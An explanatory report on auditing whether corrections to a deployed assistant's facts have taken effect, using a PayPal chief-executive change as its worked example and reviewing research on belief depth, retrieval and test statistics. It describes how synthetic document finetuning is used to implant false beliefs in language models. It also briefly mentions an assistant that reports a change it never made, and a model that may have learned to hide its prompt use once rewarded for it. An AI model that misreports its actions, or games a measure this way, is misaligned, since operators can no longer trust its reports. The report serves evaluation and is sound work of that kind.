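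Warning users that answers may be wrong probably isn't enough to satisfy the accuracy principle in European data protection law. A task force of European data protection authorities reached that conclusion in preliminary views published in May 2024, though it said such warnings help with transparency.

The Norwegian complaint also raises the question of what an operator has to correct. If the duty covers only the model's answers, a reliable web search could be sufficient. If it also covers what the weights contain, blocking an answer would not be enough, and an ordinary weight edit might not be either, because it often leaves the old fact in the model.

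## How to audit whether a correction has taken effect

If an operator asks a corrected assistant who runs PayPal and it answers "Enrique Lores", the operator has checked only one question. The assistant may still address a letter to Alex Chriss, or may no longer name him when asked who ran the company in 2025. An audit has to test the answers and actions that depend on the new fact as well as those that should stay the same, with enough tests to make a hidden failure unlikely. Researchers have developed most of the necessary tests separately, but they did not try a complete audit on a deployed assistant in any of their studies.

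### Belief depth

The most thorough test comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They wanted to know whether a model treats a newly added fact like the facts it learned in ordinary training. They call this belief depth and measure three properties:

- Generality: the model uses the fact in related tasks and reasoning, even when nobody mentions it.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the fact when it reasons for longer or when someone argues against it.
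- Internal similarity: the model's activations for the fact resemble its activations for true statements.

One of the facts they added was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model would apply this fact in other contexts, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. A comparable question about PayPal is how long its chief executive has been in the job. In December 2026 the answer is about nine months for Lores, but it would be more than three years if Chriss still had the job.

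To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. To measure internal similarity, they trained linear probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the added facts.

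All 24 facts were false, and they fell into four classes.

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Training text about a recent event |
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |

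### Training on synthetic documents

The method that did best was synthetic document finetuning, a form of continued pretraining aimed at one fact:

1. A language model writes a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true.
2. It plans many kinds of document that would exist in that world, such as news articles and textbook chapters, then writes and revises them.
3. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations.
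4. They train the model on the mixture with LoRA and the next-word objective.

The main runs used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages per fact. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact, and the effect usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

Slocum and colleagues compared this with two methods that need fewer resources on Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit.

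| Method | Uses the fact in related tasks | Keeps to it when challenged | Looks true to an ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually | Often gives it up | Usually |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

The main exceptions were the egregious facts. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could also identify it as wrong when asked to criticize a text. AlphaEdit also had a harder task than it was designed for, because the researchers had to break each story into single-sentence edits, far more than a change of chief executive would need.

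More reasoning made little difference to the trained models. When Qwen3-32B wrote up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before answering, it changed its answer in 10% of cases or fewer. The facts also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although the training documents were in English.

A stricter probe still found traces of the training. The researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B and trained a probe to tell the false ones from the true ones. It identified most of the false facts, but missed all the after-cutoff ones and three of the five before-cutoff ones.

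Testing only with direct questions can miss differences in how well models use a fact. In one experiment, researchers kept the number of training documents fixed and varied how many different writing prompts were used to produce them. Models trained on more varied documents scored about the same on direct questions but were much better at using the fact in related tasks.

The scoring was lenient in that the grading model excluded ambiguous answers. For events after the cutoff, it also excluded refusals, which made up about 20% of the trained model's responses and 50% of the original's. An audit should count refusals as a separate result, because a user who gets one still has no current answer.

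### From false facts to true corrections

PayPal's change of chief executive resembles two of the four classes because, for a model with an early cutoff, it is a plausible event after the cutoff that also contradicts years of text about Chriss. Synthetic documents worked well for both the before-cutoff and after-cutoff classes, so they would probably work for PayPal too. The PayPal documents should also be easier to prepare, because an operator can start from real press releases and filings. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that whether a belief holds across situations depends mostly on its content and less on how the model acquired it. That is encouraging for true corrections, but the paper also recommends checking each fact separately.

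Some of the measures need changing. Slocum and colleagues counted a model as a success when it defended the new fact against every argument. An operator wants the model to resist a user who merely insists that Chriss is still in charge, but to accept a filing that announces Lores's successor. A model that no evidence could persuade would keep saying that Lores is in charge after the successor had taken over.

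The internal test is also harder to interpret. A truth probe can compare "cakes bake at 350°F" with "cakes bake at 450°F" because only one of them was ever true. "Alex Chriss runs PayPal" was true for more than two years, so a high score might reflect correct knowledge of the past. An operator using such a probe would have to put a date in every statement.

Another experiment suggests that labeling training text as false does little to keep a model from believing it. The researchers added a notice to each synthetic document stating that its purpose was to make models believe something false. This weakened the models' belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. Marking old web pages as outdated before training on them may therefore not stop a model from learning the old value.

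*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* raises the more basic objection that language models have belief-like tendencies rather than well-defined beliefs that can be measured. Auditors can leave that question open and report the results of each kind of test separately instead of combining them into a single belief score.

### Later results with the same method

Later studies support the tests more clearly than they support the training method. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, reused most of the behavioral tests on Qwen3-8B with 25 different false facts. A model trained on documents about a single fact again held up best against challenges. But this training made the model worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, as measured by how likely it was to call each one "real" or "fictional". Three standard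 tests of general ability showed no damage. The harm may come partly from training on falsehoods, so it could be smaller for true corrections.

That study's main aim was to train one model to accept any fact placed in a special part of its prompt. The researchers counted an answer as a success only if it used the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions about facts that weren't in the training data, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on documents about 10,000 facts. An operator supplying a true correction would usually want the model to name its source, so an audit would need to require that mention rather than count it as a failure.

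Other researchers found that models could repeat a fact without acting on it. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe this as one of their biggest difficulties at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. Their models, mainly gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, answered direct questions correctly but often reasoned and acted as before in other tasks. Training on documents that resembled the target task helped. The training also had side effects, such as gibberish at the end of 2–10% of gpt-oss-120b's responses.

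*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* similarly reports that synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's answers to direct questions but not its behavior in later tasks, though these documents concerned attitudes as much as facts. *MedKIT* (2026), a study of medical knowledge, also found that updates improved recall but rarely produced knowledge that the model could use. An auditor therefore can't assume that the positive results for Llama 3.3 70B will hold for another model, and has to include real tasks in the audit.

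### An audit for PayPal

The following procedure applies to all three remedies. The last column separates what experiments support from what is a reasonable proposal.

| Step | What the operator does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records the source and the effective dates | Large models can apply an end date when they receive one; the record itself is a proposal |
| 2 | Lists every place that holds the fact | Proposal |
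| 3 | Maps the consequences | Listing related facts improves editing; there is no proven way to find them all |
| 4 | Writes eight kinds of test | Experiments support most kinds; action tests have the least evidence |
| 5 | Runs the tests before and after the correction | Experiments |
| 6 | Runs them with retrieval on and off | Experiments show that documents can override the weights; using the comparison for diagnosis is a proposal |
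| 7 | Repeats them after every later update | Experiments for changes to weights; a proposal for other software |

For PayPal, the auditor's first step is to record both changes of chief executive, with the regulatory filing as the source. The auditor also records the announcement date, 3 February, in a separate field so that nobody mistakes it for the start of Lores's term.

In the second step, the operator lists the model versions in use, the document collection and its search index, cached summaries, memory notes, standing instructions and letter templates. A search for "Chriss" will find many of the affected items, but it will miss a note such as "PayPal's chief executive prefers phone calls", which was about Chriss but doesn't name him. It will also find statements that should stay, such as his signature on a 2025 contract.

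The map of consequences uses the three groups of questions described earlier. Someone who knows the business should add the consequences that matter most to it. For example, a company that sends legal notices to PayPal has more to lose from a wrong addressee than from a wrong answer about HP.

### Eight kinds of test

| Kind | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who is PayPal's chief executive? | Enrique Lores |
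| Paraphrased | Who heads PayPal Holdings these days? | Lores |
| Reverse | Which company does Enrique Lores run? | PayPal |
| Multi-hop | Which computer maker did PayPal's chief executive use to run? | HP |
| False premise | Write to PayPal's chief executive, Alex Chriss, about our contract | The assistant points out the change or addresses Lores |
| Historical | Who ran PayPal on 15 February 2026? | Jamie Miller |
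| Unrelated | In which year did eBay spin off PayPal? | 2015, as before |
| Action-based | Update the contact sheet for our payment suppliers | The saved sheet lists Lores |

The operator should write several questions of each kind, in every language the assistant supports, and ask some of them with a date and some without. In the action test, the tester has to open the saved contact sheet, because an assistant can report a change that it never made. The false-premise tests should also include a user who claims, without evidence, that Lores has already left.

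Software can write many of the historical questions. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a table of facts with start and end dates, like the table of PayPal's chief executives. A program applies 13 relations between two periods, such as "before" and "during", looks up the answers in the table, and has a language model phrase the questions. The phrasing was accurate in 91.5% of cases, so a person still has to check them.

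The program can also produce questions with no answer, such as "Which PayPal chief executive took office in 2025?" An assistant that has just learned a new name may wrongly give that name as the answer. Among the older models in that study, GPT-4o got 62.4% of such questions right and Mixtral 8x7B only 7.8%, even with the relevant table rows in the prompt.

The auditor should hide some questions from whoever makes the correction. Sutradhar and Roger later rewarded their model for using a fact without citing the prompt, which was also their main measure of success. They warn that this makes the measure harder to trust, because the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without treating the fact any differently. Similarly, an engineer who trains a model on the audit questions will get a good score, but that score will be little evidence of how the model answers other questions.

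### Before and after

Running the audit before the correction shows how much the correction has to change. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the original model already appeared to accept many of the after-cutoff facts, because the false versions were plausible. Without that baseline, the researchers could have credited the training with answers the model would have given anyway.

*Correction and Corruption* (2026) sets out conditions for a fair comparison. The tester has to use the same questions both times, apply the same rule for what counts as correct, and specify exactly what changed in between. As with continued pretraining, the tester should list the individual answers gained and lost, because gains can offset losses in the total.

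The operator should also run the system twice before the correction, because an assistant's answers often vary between runs. If those two runs disagree on 4 of 200 unrelated questions, then 5 disagreements after the correction are no evidence of damage.

An audit should report results for changed and unchanged facts in separate columns, because a combined score can hide a failed correction. *Can an Agent Rethink What It Knows?* (2026) is a study of how an agent updates its memory of a scene. After eight update steps, one version had learned the changed fact in only 12 of 192 cases but still had 566 of 576 unchanged facts right. Its combined accuracy was 75%, although the correction had failed 94% of the time. After 32 steps, it had learned the change in 190 cases and had every fact right in 182. The share of cases with every fact right is the most useful single number, because a user needs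 the correction to work without losing other facts.

### With and without retrieval

Slocum and colleagues gave their models search results that contradicted an added fact, and the models often abandoned it. Search results that supported a falsehood swayed the original model about as much. A test with retrieval on therefore reveals little about the weights. Running a second test with retrieval off helps to locate a fault, though that test alone reveals little about the answers users get from a searching assistant.

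| Answer with retrieval off | Answer with retrieval on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chriss | Lores | The correction depends on the search and fails whenever the assistant doesn't search |
| Lores | Chriss | An outdated document, note or search result is overriding the model |
| Chriss | Chriss | The search found no current document, or the model ignored it |
| Lores | Lores | Both routes work for this question |

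If the operator chose retrieval refresh as the remedy, the answer "Chriss" is expected when retrieval is off and doesn't count as a failure. That answer is still worth recording because it shows what users will get if the search breaks down. The operator should also run some tests with an outdated page deliberately placed among the search results, and should test memory notes the same way, once with an empty memory and once with a copy of real notes.

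### After every later update

A correction that passes a test can fail after later corrections are made. To check for this, Cai and colleagues retested all earlier edits as they added new ones in batches of 100, up to 5,000. *MedKIT* retested a fixed sample of earlier facts after every second batch. Further training raised scores by up to 50 percentage points at first, but scores on the earlier facts fell by 20 to 30 points after later batches. With retrieval, scores barely fell over time, though retrieval had hardly improved them in that study.

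*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge a model seemed to have lost can return after brief training on loosely related data. An operator who trains a corrected model to write in a new style should therefore check that it hasn't gone back to naming Chriss.

The fact will change again, so it is worth testing whether the system can accept another correction. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes a test in which researchers edited 1,000 facts to the right answers, then to wrong ones, then back again. An operator could do the same on a test copy of the assistant by changing the answer to an invented successor to Lores, then restoring the real answer.

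A new search index, a revised prompt or updated memory software should trigger a retest, as should new weights. A short set of perhaps 30 questions could run automatically each time, with the full set reserved for new models and new corrections.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a corrected assistant fails a proportion p of all the questions it might receive, and the tester draws n of them independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

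p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three hundred tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%, but only for the kind of question the tester sampled. If an engineer wrote all 300, that limit doesn't cover the stranger things that users ask, so some questions should come from real conversations.

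A high score on each consequence can still leave a poor chance that everything is right. If 20 consequences are independent and the assistant gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

For a 95% chance of getting all 20 right, it would need about 99.7% on each.

Tests about a single fact are not independent, however. If the assistant hasn't connected PayPal's chief executive with HP, it will probably fail all 30 phrasings of that question, and if it has, it will probably pass most of them. A rough correction treats n prompts in groups of m as a smaller number of independent ones:

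effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten consequences, 30 phrasings of each and ρ = 0.5, the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 19 independent tests, so a clean result rules out only failure rates above about 14%. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to ten tests, and the limit rises to 26%. Testing more consequences therefore improves an audit more than adding phrasings does, and asking one question 300 times tests only that question.

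The operator can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, so they have to take it from earlier runs that had failures, or simply report that the 300 prompts covered ten consequences. The scene-memory study similarly reported that its 192 observations came from only 16 configurations.

Dependence has the opposite effect on the 36% figure, raising it. If all 20 consequences depend on the same step, such as recalling Lores's name, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that all are right could be as high as 95%.

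### Faults in the answer key

A test becomes unreliable when its expected answers go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, compared the answers in five popular test sets with current information from the web. As of 19 July 2025, 24–64% of the answers to time-sensitive questions differed from the current ones. One set still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. On another, GPT-4o mini gave the current answer to 24% of these questions and would have been marked wrong each time.

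The figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers' web search was about 90% accurate in a manual check. The 64% comes from a set of yes/no questions, and most of those answers are unlikely to have reversed in six years. But even an answer key with a 10% error rate can't be used to verify a 1% failure rate.

An audit should give each expected answer a validity period and recheck the answer on the day of the test. This includes answers that the correction should not affect. For example, tests written in October and run in December would have an outdated name for PayPal's finance chief.

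A model can also give the right answer but get the dates wrong in its explanation. Kim and colleagues asked eight models questions about current facts and checked the dates in their explanations. On the questions drawn from Wikipedia, the models named the right person or thing 56.9% of the time on average, but gave both the right answer and the right dates only 35.2% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 73.9% and 48.8%. On questions about same-sex marriage law, the averages were 83.5% and 40.7%. All eight models are now several generations old.

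An assistant might name Lores as PayPal's chief executive but give 3 February, the date of the announcement, as his start date. It would pass the direct test but give the wrong name when asked who was chief executive on 15 February. Testers should ask for both the name and the start date and score the two answers separately.

Automatic graders also make errors. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the model that checked the dates was right in 91.1% of the cases they reviewed by hand. A grader that misjudges 9% of answers, whether right or wrong, would flag about 27 out of 300 correct answers as failures. A person therefore has to read every flagged answer, plus a random sample of the passes to estimate how many real failures the grader misses.

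The grader's knowledge may also be outdated, and a grader trained before 2026 could mark "Lores" as wrong. Sutradhar and Roger gave their grader two descriptions, one of the real world and one of the world in which the false fact held, without revealing which was which. The grader only had to decide which description an answer matched. An operator can do the same with descriptions of PayPal under Chriss and under Lores. For a simple question, a program that looks for the two names may be even more reliable, if it can handle an answer such as "Lores, who replaced Chriss".

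### What an outsider can establish

Someone who can only send questions to an assistant can prove that it failed by saving an answer that names Chriss in December 2026, along with the full conversation and the time. They can also estimate a failure rate for a chosen set of questions and repeat the test to see whether the error persists.

A clean result is harder to interpret, because the outsider may not know exactly what was tested. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) describes this problem, although Claude Opus 5.5 was the auditor in that study, not the system under test. The researchers used the model through an ordinary account, under a general name instead of a dated version. They couldn't set how randomly it chose its words, and the interface added the date, the model's name and other text to each session, so they say their results describe the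 model as it was served on that day. Anyone who audits a public assistant faces the same limits.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Did the assistant give an outdated answer? | Query access |
| How often does it fail on a given set of questions? | Query access, for the version and settings tested |
| Did it search, and which page or note did it rely on? | Logs, unless the interface shows this |
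| When did the operator make the correction, and where? | The operator's change records |
| Do private notes or summaries still contain the old value? | Access to those stores |
| Does the old fact remain in the weights? | Weights; an outdated answer with retrieval off can also prove it |
| Did the update change only what the operator declared? | The weights from before and after it |

Even if the assistant names Lores with search off, an unusual prompt may still bring back the old fact. Methods such as the drift probe need the model's activations, which developers of closed models rarely share. Customers could instead ask for a dated model name, a way to switch off search, and a log of the sources behind each answer. These would settle most disputes about a stale fact without requiring the developer to share the weights.

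### What the audit record should contain

| Entry | Content for PayPal |
|---|---|
| The change | Chriss to Miller on 2 February 2026, Miller to Lores on 1 March |
| Source | The regulatory filing, and the date on which someone checked it |
| Correction | Who made it, when, by which method, in which places, and the versions before and after |
| Consequences | The list used for testing, including questions deliberately left open, such as PayPal's strategy |
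| Tests | Exact prompts, expected answers with validity periods, the date given to the assistant, and the search and memory settings |
| Pass mark | The number and kind of failures allowed, set before the first run |
| Results | Every answer before and after, refusals, the grader's decisions and the human checks |
| Limits | The number of separate consequences tested, and anything the auditor couldn't see |
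| Next test | The events that trigger a repeat, and the person responsible |

Operators should keep superseded entries in the record. In the system designed by Lyu and Wang, a fact that stops being true leaves the active set but keeps its source, its dates and the reason it was withdrawn. An operator who keeps these entries can later explain why it was correct to address a letter to Chriss in January 2026 but not in April.
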